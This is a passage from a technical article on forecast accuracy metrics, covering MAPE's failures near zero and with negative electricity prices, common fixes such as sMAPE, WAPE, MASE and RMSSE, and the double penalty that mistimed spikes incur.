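Dividing by the absolute value, as this report's formula does, gives 200 percent instead. But a forecast of −30 also scores 200 percent, even though it gets the direction right and only the amount wrong. A factory that acted on the forecast of 10 would expect to pay for electricity when it would actually be paid to use it. The 100 percent limit on under-forecasts also disappears once forecasts can be negative, since a forecast of −5 for an actual value of 1 is 600 percent off.

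Kolassa's broader rule is that percentages only make sense for quantities whose ratios are meaningful, which excludes quantities such as temperature. A forecast of 11°C on a day that reaches 10°C is 10 percent too high. In Fahrenheit, the same forecast is 51.8°F against an actual 50°F, which is 3.6 percent too high.

### Electricity prices

Day-ahead electricity prices have all of these problems. A daily auction sets the price for every period of the next day, and wind and solar farms, which have almost no fuel costs, can push prices to zero or below. Grivas, Mandrup and Sauri (2026), in *A Comparison of High-Dimensional Variable Selection Procedures for Electricity Spot Price Forecasting*, note that prices tend to "stick" at exactly zero.

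Lago, Marcjasz and colleagues (2020) showed how this affects published scores in *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices*. They tested eight models, four neural networks and four linear regressions, on two years of prices in each of five markets. The table gives the range of scores across the models, with MAE in each market's currency per megawatt-hour.

| Market | MAE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| Nordic countries | 1.72–1.99 | 5–6% |
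| PJM (eastern United States) | 2.96–3.48 | 29–33% |
| Belgium | 6.07–6.92 | 23–33% |
| France | 4.12–4.68 | 15–19% |
| Germany | 3.60–4.28 | 83–133% |

The German forecasts mostly had smaller errors in euros than the French ones, but their MAPE was five to eight times as high. Lago and colleagues attribute this to German prices that were negative or very close to zero.

The first neural network had a German MAE of 3.60 euros and a MAPE of 103 percent. Hours when the price was at least 10 euros away from zero can have contributed at most 36 points to that MAPE, because each error was divided by at least 10 euros and the average error across all hours was 3.60 euros. At least 67 points, about two thirds of the score, must have come from hours when the price was within 10 euros of zero.

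The best of the eight models by MAPE also differed from the best by MAE in every market except the Nordic one. In Germany, the two networks with the lowest MAE scored 3.60 and 3.61, but a third network, with an MAE of 3.63, had the lowest MAPE, at 83 percent. Lago and colleagues concluded that researchers who forecast electricity prices should avoid MAPE.

The problem can also vary over time within a single market. *Analyzing Uncertainty Quantification in Statistical and Deep Learning Models* (2025) covers German prices from October 2018 to November 2024. Negative prices occurred regularly except between mid-2021 and the end of 2022, when prices were volatile and had large spikes. During those months, a model could easily have had its largest errors in euros but some of its lowest percentage errors.

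Several recent studies have dropped MAPE. Grivas and colleagues acknowledge that percentages make it easier to compare countries with different price levels, but they reject MAPE because it becomes extremely large when actual values are near zero and is undefined at zero. *Benchmarking Pre-Trained Time Series Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) uses a symmetric variant, which divides by the sum of the absolute values of the actual price and the forecast, because zero values make MAPE unstable. *Deep Time-Series Models Meet Volatility* (2026), a study of Australian prices, uses five metrics, including the symmetric variant but not MAPE itself.

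Other studies still report MAPE. Pratap has some justification for doing so, since none of the Indian prices in the main test was below 411 rupees. MAPE is harder to defend in *NSW-EPNews*, where Bi, Jin and colleagues (2025) forecast half-hourly prices in New South Wales one day ahead. They warn that MAPE is unstable near zero and that near-zero prices are common in Australia, but they still report it after leaving out the half-hours with a price of exactly zero. Their MAPE scores run from 458 to 3,714 percent.

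Two of their models show how this affects a comparison. ARIMA, a classical statistical model, extrapolates from past prices alone, while the linear regression also uses temperatures and news text. MAE is in Australian dollars per megawatt-hour.

| Test period | ARIMA, MAE | Regression, MAE | ARIMA, MAPE | Regression, MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2024 | **54.6** | 69.5 | 1,042% | **812%** |
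| 2022–2024 | **66.8** | 85.8 | 1,613% | **1,329%** |
| 2024 | **89.1** | 90.2 | 1,714% | **1,599%** |

ARIMA has lower MAE and RMSE than the regression in all three periods, but higher MAPE. The bound used for Germany applies here. Over 2020–2024, ARIMA's MAE is 54.6 dollars, so half-hours with prices at least 30 dollars away from zero can contribute at most 54.6 / 30, or about 182 percentage points, to its MAPE of 1,042%. More than four fifths of its MAPE must therefore come from half-hours with prices within 30 dollars of zero. For comparison, most prices on a sample day printed by Bi and colleagues are between 30 and 60 dollars.

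## Do the common fixes for MAPE work?

Most fixes for MAPE change the number that each error is divided by, and a few leave out the time steps where the actual value is zero or close to it. A fix can prevent infinite scores and still favor a poor forecast, so each one needs checking for both problems. Dividing every error in a series by the same number ranks forecasts of that series exactly as MAE or RMSE does. If the divisor changes from step to step, the fix favors a forecast other than the median or mean, often one with no standard name.

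### Leaving out small values

The simplest fix computes MAPE only over the set *K* of steps where the actual value exceeds some threshold τ. With *e* for the size of the error at each step, the formula is:

$$\frac{100}{|K|}\sum_{i \in K} \frac{e_i}{|y_i|}, \qquad K = \{i : |y_i| > \tau\}, \qquad e_i = |y_i - \hat{y}_i|$$

In the running example, dropping the single value of 0.1 moves forecast B from worst to best. Its score falls from 249 to 13 percent, while A gets 141 and C gets 96. That seems fair, because B's miss of 1.9 kWh in a quiet hour hardly mattered.

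The drawback is that forecasts for the dropped steps no longer affect the score. B could have predicted 1,000 kWh for the quiet hour and still scored 13 percent. On an intermittent series, this strongly favors forecasts that are too high. Lokad's item from earlier sells one unit every three days on average. If the evaluator drops the days without a sale, a forecast of zero scores 100 percent and the true mean of 1/3 scores 69 percent, but a forecast of one unit every day scores 8 percent. A shop that relied on this score would order three times what it sells.

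Prestwich and colleagues note that many commercial packages report a MAPE even for series that contain zeros. According to *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, some packages ignore the errors at the steps where the actual value is zero, which makes sense only if the accuracy of those forecasts doesn't matter. Users may not know that their software does this.

Dropping only the exact zeros, as the Australian price study in the previous section did, leaves the near-zero values in. *Hopformer* (2026), which presents a forecasting model, applies the same rule but states it explicitly, computing MAPE over every nonzero target, however small.

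An evaluator can also drop any series on which MAPE is undefined. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compares TimesFM-3, a large pretrained forecasting model from Google, with classical methods on simulated data from eight processes. One process is intermittent, and every series from it contains a zero, so the MAPE results omit it. The error measures disagree most on this process. On another process, a seasonal naive forecast has the lowest MAPE, while an automatically chosen ARIMA model has the lowest scaled error for all but the shortest series.

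Some evaluators drop the largest percentage errors instead of the smallest actual values, so each forecast is scored without its own worst step. In the running example, this removes the spike that A predicted for the wrong hour (900 percent) and B's error in the quiet hour (1,900 percent), and both end up at 13 percent. Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, object that percentage errors have a long tail on one side only, so cutting it off biases the average. Taking the median of the percentage errors has a similar effect. A and B both get a median of zero, because each is exact at six or more of the eight steps.

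### A floor or a constant in the denominator

Another fix keeps every step but stops the denominator from getting too small. The evaluator either sets a floor *f* or adds a constant *c*:

$$\frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e_i}{\max(|y_i|, f)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e_i}{|y_i| + c}$$

With a floor of 1 kWh, A scores 124 percent, B 35 percent and C 84 percent. But the ranking can depend on which floor someone chooses.

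| Floor | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 kWh | 124% | 249% | **84%** |
| 0.25 kWh | 124% | 106% | **84%** |
| 0.5 kWh | 124% | **59%** | 84% |
| 1 kWh | 124% | **35%** | 84% |

B goes from last to first as the floor rises from 0.1 to 0.5 kWh, and nothing in the data determines which floor is right. B's ranking changes because a floor limits the weight of any value to 1/*f*, which moves the best forecast up from the reweighted median towards the ordinary one. Once the floor is higher than every actual value, the score is the MAE divided by *f*.

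Even with a floor, a forecast of zero can also still win on an intermittent series. On Lokad's item, with a floor of one unit, the zero forecast has an error of 28 percent, compared with 44 percent for the true mean.

A floor is easiest to defend when it has a practical meaning. For example, a network operator might decide that errors matter relative to consumption when consumption is above 1 kWh, and in absolute terms below that. The operator should then set the floor before seeing any forecasts.

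### Symmetric MAPE

Symmetric MAPE divides each error by the average of the actual value and the forecast:

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{200}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e_i}{|y_i| + |\hat{y}_i|}$$

The score for any single step, like the overall score, runs from 0 to 200 percent. Some authors replace the 200 with 100, which halves every score. Swapping the actual value and the forecast doesn't change the result. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* traces the idea to Makridakis in 1993 and says that most early forecasting competitions used it heavily. *Evaluating Accuracy (or Error) Measures*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, preferred it, along with mean squared error, for reporting the results of a forecasting method.

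Despite its name, symmetric MAPE treats forecasts above and below the same actual value differently. If the actual value is 10, a forecast of 5 has an error of 67 percent and a forecast of 15 has an error of 40 percent. Low forecasts do worse, the reverse of the bias in MAPE. In Kolassa and Martin's die example, the best forecast is 2 under MAPE and 4 under symmetric MAPE, slightly above the average roll of 3.5.

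In the running example, A scores 41 percent, B 43 and C 160. Forecast A, the only one with a spike, finally comes first, but only because of the quiet hour. B's miss of 1.9 kWh in that hour counts as 181 percent, while each of A's misses of 18 kWh counts as 164. Without that hour, A would score 47 percent and B 23.

*Benchmarking Pre-Trained Time Series Models for Electricity Price Forecasting*, which covers 2024 prices in five European countries, states that this denominator "improves robustness against zero values". It does make an infinite score much less likely. But when the actual value is zero, each term becomes

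$$\frac{200\,|0 - \hat{y}|}{0 + |\hat{y}|} = 200$$

for every forecast except zero itself. If the price turns out to be exactly zero, a forecast of 1 cent and a forecast of 500 euros both get the maximum penalty. The same happens whenever the price and the forecast have opposite signs, because the size of the error then equals the sum in the denominator. A forecast of 1 euro for a price of −1 euro scores as badly as possible. Symmetric MAPE is therefore least able to tell good forecasts from bad ones at the prices where it was supposed to help.

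Among that benchmark's three simplest methods, repeating the price from the same hour of the previous day had the lowest MAE and RMSE. Repeating the last known price, which gives a flat line for the whole next day, had the lowest symmetric MAPE. The benchmark doesn't explain the reversal, but symmetric MAPE's bias against low forecasts may be part of the reason. Suppose the midday price was 1 euro yesterday and is 20 today. A forecast of 1 is off by 19 euros and has a symmetric percentage error of 181 percent, while a flat forecast of 60 is off by 40 euros but has an error of only 100 percent.

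If the actual value and the forecast are both zero, the sMAPE term is 0/0 and the evaluator needs a rule for it. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a pharmaceutical sales forecasting system, recommends that evaluators state their rule. The choice can reverse a ranking. If 0/0 counts as zero error, a constant forecast of zero for Lokad's item scores 57 percent and the true mean scores 174 percent. If the evaluator skips such steps, the zero forecast is scored only on days with a sale, and its score rises to 200 percent, the worst possible.

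Suilin's variant adds a floor to the denominator:

$$\frac{200}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e_i}{\max(|y_i| + |\hat{y}_i| + 0.1,\; 0.6)}$$

*An Accurate and Fully-Automated Ensemble Model for Weekly Time Series Forecasting* (2020) used a version of sMAPE with a floor on the denominator for datasets with zeros, such as web traffic. This version no longer gives every wrong forecast of a zero the same penalty, but its score depends on the unit. If a home uses no electricity and the forecast is 0.1 kWh, the error is 33 percent when measured in kilowatt-hours and 199.8 percent when measured in watt-hours. The floor therefore suits counts such as page views better than quantities measured in several units.

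### Arctangent percentage error

Kim and Kim (2016), in *A new metric of absolute percentage error for intermittent demand forecasts*, took a different approach. They drew a right-angled triangle whose two short sides are the actual value and the error. MAPE uses the slope of the long side, which has no upper limit as the actual value approaches zero. Kim and Kim used its angle, which can't exceed a right angle:

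$$\text{MAAPE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \arctan\left(\frac{e_i}{|y_i|}\right)$$

The result is in radians, with a maximum of π/2, or about 1.57. Small percentage errors barely change, so an error of 10 percent (0.1) becomes 0.0997. Large errors shrink much more, so an error of 900 percent (9) becomes 1.46 and one of 1,900 percent (19) becomes 1.52.

This removes most of MAPE's preference for low forecasts. The best forecast for the die is 3, which is also one of the best under MAE. But the metric has the same problem at zero as symmetric MAPE. If the actual value is zero, any nonzero forecast gets the maximum error of 1.57, no matter how close it is, and a forecast of zero gives 0/0. This is a serious limitation for a metric proposed for intermittent series, where most of the actual values may be zero.

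In the running example, A scores 0.27, B 0.28 and C 0.67. A's narrow lead again depends on the quiet hour. Without that hour, A scores 0.31 and B 0.10.

### Total error over total actual

The weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) adds up all the errors before dividing:

$$\text{WAPE} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} |y_i|}$$

A single small actual value can no longer make the score extremely large. In the running example, the actual values sum to 32.1 kWh, so A scores 36 / 32.1, or 112 percent, while B scores 62 percent and C scores 98 percent. The score is still a percentage, which managers can read as the share of total volume that the forecasts got wrong.

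*Cross-Temporal Forecast Reconciliation at Digital Platforms with Machine Learning* (2024) says the metric is popular at delivery platforms because it allows comparisons between areas of different sizes, works on data containing zeros, and gives more weight to busy periods, when accurate forecasts matter most.

WAPE has the same denominator for every forecast of the same data, so the median scores best, as it does under MAE, and the median of an intermittent series is often zero. A forecast of zero always has a WAPE of 100 percent, because its errors equal the actual values. For Lokad's item, forecasting the true mean gives an expected error of 143 percent of demand, so a forecast of zero scores much better. Zero would also score better than forecast A in the running example.

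WAPE is undefined when every actual value in the test period is zero. This is fairly common for a single slow-selling product. If the sales of Lokad's item follow a Poisson distribution, about one week in ten has no sales. The chance of no sales over four weeks is below one in 10,000.

WAPE can be averaged across products or pooled, and the results can differ widely. Suppose one product sells 1,000 units with a total error of 100, and another sells 10 units with a total error of 10. Their WAPEs are 10 and 100 percent, which average 55 percent. Adding up the errors and sales first gives a pooled WAPE of 110 / 1,010, or 11 percent. *Phorecaster365* warns that these are different statistics. The pooled WAPE describes the company's total volume, while the average describes a typical product but lets a product with tiny sales dominate again. In 412 series from a consumer goods manufacturer, Davydenko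 and Fildes found extreme values when they divided errors by each product's mean sales.

*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* points out that WAPE is also hard to interpret when the test period includes a strong trend or a sudden change of level. If sales collapse halfway through the period, the total that WAPE divides by falls, so the errors from before the collapse look larger.

### Scaled errors

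Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler proposed a different denominator in 2006, in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*. Their mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the MAE by the average error that a naive forecast made in the history of the series, before the forecast origin:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{Q}, \qquad Q = \frac{|y_{m+1} - y_1| + |y_{m+2} - y_2| + \dots + |y_T - y_{T-m}|}{T-m}$$

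Here *T* is the number of past values. With *m* = 1, the naive forecast repeats the previous value, and with *m* = 24 on hourly data it repeats the value from the same hour the day before.

Hyndman and Koehler argue for MASE because its denominator, *Q*, is rarely zero. Percentage errors fail if a single actual value is zero, and errors relative to the naive error at the same step fail if two consecutive values are equal, as they were in one of their three test series. *Q* is zero only if the naive forecast was exact throughout the history, which with *m* = 1 means that every value in the history was the same. MASE was the only measure in their tables that worked for all three series. They called it the best available measure of forecast accuracy and proposed it as the standard.

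To apply MASE to the running example, suppose the eight hours before the forecast had the same values as the eight hours in the table. The seven absolute changes from hour to hour add up to 39.8 kWh, so their average, *Q*, is 5.69 kWh. A scores 0.79, B 0.44 and C 0.69. All three scores are below 1, so each forecast had a smaller average error than the one-step naive forecast had over the earlier eight hours.

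If the household had been away and used a steady 0.2 kWh in each of those eight hours, *Q* would be zero and MASE undefined. If one of those readings had been 0.21 kWh, *Q* would be at most 0.003 and B's score would be over 800. Neither change would affect the forecasts or the actual values being scored. Prestwich and colleagues mention as an objection to MASE that two series with identical demand and forecasts can get different scores because their histories differ.

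The one-step denominator causes another problem for multi-step forecasts, because it is usually easier to predict one step ahead than many. If a series is a random walk, which moves up or down by an independent random amount at every step, the average error grows with the square root of the horizon. Even the best possible forecast for step 28 then has an average error about 5.3 (√28) times the one-step error. A MASE of 5 at that step would be excellent, but readers often treat anything above 1 as a failure. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* suggests basing the denominator on naive forecasts over the same horizon, but notes that this is harder to compute and explain.

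### Should ratios be averaged?

Davydenko and Fildes criticised how MASE averages over series. If a method has half the naive error on one series and twice the naive error on another, the average ratio is (0.5 + 2) / 2 = 1.25, so the method appears 25 percent worse than the naive forecast. If the naive error is divided by the method's error instead, the average is again 1.25, so the naive forecast appears worse. Davydenko and Fildes also found that short series tend to have small denominators, which produce outliers like those in MAPE.

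They proposed averaging with a geometric mean, which gives √(0.5 × 2) = 1. Each series contributes the ratio *r* of the method's MAE to the benchmark's MAE, weighted by its number of forecasts *n*:

$$\text{AvgRelMAE} = \left(\prod_{i} r_i^{\,n_i}\right)^{1/\sum_i n_i}$$

Davydenko (2010), an earlier study of managers' adjustments to statistical sales forecasts, showed how much this can matter. It used the statistical forecast as the benchmark, so that forecast scored 1.00 on both relative measures.

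| Measure | Statistical forecast | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE, most extreme 2% trimmed | **34.5%** | 37.2% |
| Median percentage error | 25.0% | **20.0%** |
| MASE | **1.00** | 1.02 |
| AvgRelMAE | 1.00 | **0.90** |

A company that looked at the trimmed MAPE or MASE might have told its managers to stop adjusting forecasts, but the geometric mean shows a 10 percent improvement from the adjustments. The results probably differ because the adjustments helped on most products and did a lot of damage on a few.

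The geometric mean isn't always better, however. If the few bad cases are expensive, the company should want them to count heavily, but the geometric mean can hide them because an almost perfect result on one series pulls the whole product towards zero. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* notes that a method could win this way while doing badly on every other series.

### Error relative to a naive forecast

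The ratio *r* is a useful metric for a single series too. Unlike MASE, it compares both methods over the same test period:

$$\text{RelMAE} = \frac{\text{MAE of the forecast}}{\text{MAE of the naive forecast}}$$

If the last reading before the eight hours was 2 kWh, a naive forecast repeats 2 at every step and is identical to forecast B. B therefore scores 1.00, A 1.81 and C 1.57, which makes A appear 81 percent worse than the naive forecast. If the last reading had instead been a spike of 20 kWh, the naive forecast would be 20 at every step and A's score would fall to 0.28. The ranking of the three forecasts stays the same, but which of them beat the benchmark depends on one reading. Using many forecast origins reduces the influence of any single reading.

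The ratio is undefined if the naive forecast is perfect. On an intermittent series, this happens when the last value is zero and nothing sells during the test period. Otherwise, the metric ranks forecasts of a single series in the same order as MAE, so a forecast of zero can also score best on this metric.

### Why M5 chose a squared scaled error

The M5 forecasting competition of 2020 asked entrants to predict daily sales at Walmart for the next 28 days. The data included 30,490 combinations of a product and a store, many of which sold nothing on most days, and the organisers also scored totals for products, stores and states, which made 42,840 series in all. In place of M4's combination of symmetric MAPE and a version of MASE, the organisers chose the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE):

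$$\text{RMSSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{MSE of the forecast}}{\text{mean squared day-to-day change in the history}}}$$

*M5 accuracy competition* (2021) gives two main reasons for choosing the RMSSE. On series with many zeros, absolute errors would have favoured methods that forecast close to zero, but the aim was to predict average sales. Percentage errors and errors relative to a benchmark could have involved dividing by zero, while the RMSSE was safe to compute for every series in the competition.

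Lokad's item shows the difference. The table gives long-run scores, assuming independent Poisson sales and a long history.

| Forecast every day | WAPE | MASE | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **100%** | **0.66** | 0.82 |
| 1/3 (true mean) | 143% | 0.95 | **0.71** |

MASE and WAPE solve the problem of dividing by zero but still reward the median. Squaring the errors makes the true mean win.

The organisers also started each denominator at the product's first sale, because many products went on sale after the data began. For a product launched halfway through the record, counting the zeros before launch would halve the mean squared change and raise its RMSSE by 41 percent, although its forecasts were no worse. The organisers then combined the scores by weighting each RMSSE by the product's recent sales in dollars, so that expensive and popular products counted for more.

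This choice suited the stated goal, but the mean of an intermittent series is flat. A forecast of 1/3 every day doesn't predict when the next sale will come. Rescaling can't change that, and it doesn't help a forecast like A, whose spike is the right size but comes at the wrong time.

### Division by capacity or peak

Engineers often divide errors by the capacity of a system or by its highest recorded value. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-Adaptive Weighted Ensemble Learning for Computing-Driven Dynamic Load Forecasting*, did this for the power draw of an AI computing cluster:

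$$\text{NMAE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e_i}{y_{\max}}$$

They reported an error of 0.37 percent, or 0.83 percent with the equivalent version of RMSE, and said their method was the first to bring minute-level errors for AI data centres below 1 percent.

Dividing by the peak avoids a zero denominator as long as the system is ever switched on, but it makes errors look small. Wang and colleagues write that AI training jobs can idle at around 10 percent of full capacity. At that level, an error of 0.37 percent of the peak is 3.7 percent of the actual load. The scores also depend on the single highest value, so a site with one extreme peak will appear easier to forecast than a steady one.

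Missing a spike can have almost no effect on such a score. A forecast that is exact in 999 minutes and predicts zero in the one minute when power reaches its peak would have an NMAE of 0.1 percent. The root-mean-square version is more informative, since it would be 3.2 percent for the same forecast. Wang and colleagues report 0.83 percent on that version, which rules out complete misses of this size in more than about one minute in 14,500. Their error was also 80 percent lower than that of the best rival method, which had an NMAE of 1.85 percent, and this comparison doesn't depend on the denominator.

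In the running example, dividing by the peak of 20 kWh gives 22.5 percent for A, 12.4 percent for B and 19.6 percent for C, the same ranking as MAE.

### What current benchmarks do with zero denominators

MASE is now a standard metric for large pretrained forecasting models. *$t_0$* (2026), which presents one such model, calls GIFT-Eval the standard benchmark for them. GIFT-Eval divides a model's MASE on each of 97 tasks by that of a seasonal naive forecast, and the model's overall score is the geometric mean of these ratios. Division by zero can occur in two places, because MASE divides by a naive forecast's error on the history, and each ratio divides by the seasonal naive forecast's MASE.

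Benchmarks differ in how they handle a history that makes the denominator of MASE zero. *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator, which keeps the score finite but can make it absurdly large. If the constant is 10<sup>−8</sup>, an error of 1 after a flat history would become a score of 100 million and dominate an ordinary average. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) leaves MASE undefined in such cases and records them separately. *Hopformer* also leaves it undefined.

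*fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark of 100 tasks, warns that MASE can cause problems on intermittent series but reports checking that this doesn't happen in its own tasks. It also limits each ratio to between 0.01 and 100 before taking the geometric mean, so that no single task can dominate. When a series' history is too short for a seasonal denominator, *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026) uses the one-step naive error instead, so two series in the same table may be scaled by different types of error.

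Zero denominators are a bigger problem for BOOM, a benchmark that the monitoring company Datadog built from measurements of its own computer systems. Many such series hardly ever change. *This Time is Different* (2025), which introduced BOOM, describes removing series that were constant in the history and then changed scale abnormally in the test period, because nobody could have forecast them meaningfully. Removing them is reasonable for comparing models, but it also excludes sudden jumps after a long flat period, which are what someone monitoring a server most wants to know about.

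*A Verifier from the Past* (2026) reports that even after this filtering, the seasonal naive forecast has zero error on 663 of BOOM's 7,413 tasks, about 9 percent. The leaderboard handles these separately and uses the other 6,750 for its main table. There it adds 0.00001 to each ratio before taking the geometric mean, so that a perfect score on one task doesn't make the overall result zero. A perfect score on one task then improves the overall result by only about 0.2 percent compared with matching the naive forecast on that task.

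Reporting such cases separately is the most informative of these approaches if readers look at both tables. Otherwise, a model that predicts false spikes on a constant series could do well in the main ranking but keep raising false alarms in use.

### The fixes compared

The table gives the scores of the three forecasts under each fix, with the lowest in bold. MASE and RMSSE assume a history with the same eight values, and the naive forecast in RelMAE is 2 kWh at every step.

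| Metric | A (late spike) | B (always 2) | C (always 0.1) | Best forecast | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 124% | 249% | **84%** | Reweighted median | Values at or near zero |
| MAPE without the 0.1 | 141% | **13%** | 96% | Reweighted median of the values kept | Forecasts for dropped steps cost nothing |
| MAPE with a floor of 1 | 124% | **35%** | 84% | Between the reweighted and ordinary medians | The choice of floor can decide the ranking |
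| Symmetric MAPE | **41%** | 43% | 160% | No simple name | Maximum penalty for any miss at zero |
| MAAPE | **0.27** | 0.28 | 0.67 | No simple name | Maximum penalty for any miss at zero |
| WAPE | 112% | **62%** | 98% | Median | Zero can win; undefined if all values are zero |
| MASE | 0.79 | **0.44** | 0.69 | Median | Zero can win; undefined after a constant history |
| RMSSE | 0.93 | **0.66** | 0.75 | Mean | Undefined after a constant history |
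| RelMAE | 1.81 | **1.00** | 1.57 | Median | Zero can win; undefined if the naive forecast is perfect |
| MAE / peak | 22.5% | **12.4%** | 19.6% | Median | Zero can win; one high value shrinks every error |

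## Why can a smooth forecast beat one that predicts the spikes?

All the metrics so far compare the forecast with the actual value one step at a time. A mistimed spike like the one in forecast A therefore counts as two errors, one at the step where the forecaster predicted it and one at the step where it occurred. Meteorologists call this the double penalty.

### One spike, two errors

Suppose a series is flat except for one spike, which lasts a single step and rises *h* above the base. The table gives the total error of four forecasts.

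| Forecast | Total absolute error | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Full spike at the right step | 0 | 0 |
| Full spike one step late | 2*h* | 2*h*² |
| Half a spike at both steps | *h* | *h*²/2 |
| No spike | *h* | *h*² |

Leaving the spike out adds half as much total error as mistiming it, so forecast B beat forecast A on MAE and RMSE in the running example. A spike predicted one step late adds exactly as much error as one predicted ten steps late.

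Predicting the spike can still give a lower error if the timing is reliable enough. A forecaster who names the right step with probability *p* has an expected absolute error of 2(1 − *p*)*h*, which is less than *h* when *p* is above one half. The threshold is the same for squared error.

Haben, in *Why developing household level energy forecasts is difficult*, describes someone who gets up at 7 a.m. on four weekdays and oversleeps by an hour on the fifth, which shifts the whole day's electricity use, including the evening peak. A flat forecast scores better than the usual profile on the late day, but the usual profile wins over all five days. If the evening peak lasts one hour and rises *h* above the flat forecast, the usual profile's absolute errors total 2*h*, because on the late day it predicts the peak an hour early and misses the real one. The flat forecast misses the peak every day,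 for a total of 5*h*. It would win only in a less regular household, where the peak falls in its usual hour on fewer than half of the days.

### From weather maps to electricity meters

Weather forecasters ran into the double penalty as their models became more detailed. In *The WGNE survey of verification methods for numerical prediction of weather elements*, Bougeault (2003) describes it as a common observation that high-resolution models can score worse than coarse ones. The detailed models predict sharper and stronger features, so small errors in place or time push their RMSE above that of smoother forecasts. He cites a 1983 paper by Anthes on the same problem. Forecasters still agreed that the detailed models were very useful. A model may put an isolated thunderstorm in the wrong place and still be informative about its timing and severity.

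*Distortion Representation of Forecast Errors* (Hoffman and colleagues, 1995) proposed splitting forecast error into three parts. Displacement error is the part that moving the forecast to its best fit can explain, amplitude error covers features that are too strong or too weak, and a residual covers the rest. Other meteorologists stopped requiring a match at every point. *A framework for neighbourhood verification of high resolution spatial forecasts* (Ebert) describes methods of this kind, the simplest of which averages both forecast and observations over larger areas before comparing them.

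The double penalty also affects yes-or-no warnings. Goeber and Wilson's *Why, when a model resolution is improved, do the forecasts often verify worse?* gives an example in which heavy rain falls in one of nine squares on a map. A detailed forecast puts the rain in the wrong square, while a smooth forecast spreads the same amount of water over four squares, including the right one. For rain above 1 mm, the smooth forecast has a better equitable threat score, which measures correct warnings after allowing for luck (0.16 against −0.06). But it predicts rain in four squares when only one gets any, and it doesn't show that the rain will be heavy.

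Haben, Ward and colleagues (2014), in *A new error measure for forecasts of household-level, high resolution electrical energy*, brought the problem to household electricity. They took ten weeks of half-hourly readings from 600 British homes and forecast each day of the last week in three ways:

- a flat line at the home's average consumption over the previous seven days
- a copy of the same weekday in the previous week
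- an averaged profile, built from earlier weeks after lining up their peaks

They scored each day with the 4-norm, which adds up the fourth powers of the errors and takes the fourth root. This gives missed peaks even more weight than RMSE does, but the flat line still scored at least as well as the copy of last week in 495 of the 600 homes, and at least as well as the averaged profile in 240.

Timing explains most of the 240 cases. When Haben and colleagues let forecast values shift by up to an hour and a half before scoring, the averaged profile beat the flat line in 208. In the other 32, it was no better than the flat line even with this allowance. These counts rest on one test week per home and would probably differ under MAE or RMSE. Haben's later article says the flat forecast did better in 35 percent of homes, which matches the 208 rather than all 240 (40 percent).

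The problem should fade as the demand of many homes is added together. Haben, Arora and colleagues (2021) show in *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting* that demand becomes fairly smooth beyond about 100 households. They expected the double penalty to affect small local networks too, but found no study that had tested this.

### How much should a forecast vary?

The double penalty is a special case of a more general result about squared error. Take a series, subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation, so that it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Let the forecast also have a mean of 0, with a standard deviation *s* and a correlation *r* with the actual values. Expanding the square, as Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, do, gives

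$$\text{MSE} = s^2 + 1 - 2sr = (s-r)^2 + (1-r^2)$$

The correlation *r* measures how well the ups and downs of the forecast match the real ones, and *s* measures how large they are relative to the real ones. For a given positive *r*, the MSE is lowest when *s* equals *r*, so unless the correlation is perfect, a forecast scores best when it varies less than reality. A forecast that varies as much as reality (*s* = 1) has an MSE of 2(1 − *r*), and a constant forecast at the mean (*s* = 0) has an MSE of 1.

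| Correlation *r* | As variable as reality | Best amount of variation (*s* = *r*) | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | **0.19** | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | **0.51** | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | **0.75** | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.40 | **0.91** | 1.00 |

When the correlation is below 0.5, the realistic forecast scores worse than a constant, even though only the realistic forecast contains any information. This matters more at longer horizons, where the correlation is usually lower.

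The user guide of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, ECMWF (2015), gives the same threshold for weather models. At a correlation of 0.5, their error equals that of a forecast that always gives the average for the time of year. At zero correlation, their RMSE is 41 percent higher than that forecast's, because their MSE is twice as large.

Forecast A in the running example does even worse. It contains the same eight numbers as the actual values in a different order, so it has the same mean and variance, but its correlation with the actual values is −0.10. Its MSE of 81 is 2.2 times that of a constant forecast at the mean, as the formula predicts.

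If a forecaster predicts spikes as often as they occur, and a fraction *p* of the predicted spikes arrive on time, the correlation *r* is (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of steps with a spike. When spikes are rare, *r* is almost exactly *p*, so the 0.5 threshold for *r* is nearly the same as the 0.5 threshold for *p*.

Forecasters can use the formula to lower their MSE without learning anything new about the future. Multiplying a realistic forecast by *r* leaves its correlation unchanged and lowers its MSE by a fraction (1 − *r*)/2, or 25 percent when *r* is 0.5. Some forecasters do this unintentionally. Weather services often correct their models with a regression fitted to past forecasts and observations. ECMWF (2015) explains that for forecasts several days ahead, such a correction mostly shrinks the predicted departures from normal, and so minimises the RMSE.

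### Why narrow features suffer most

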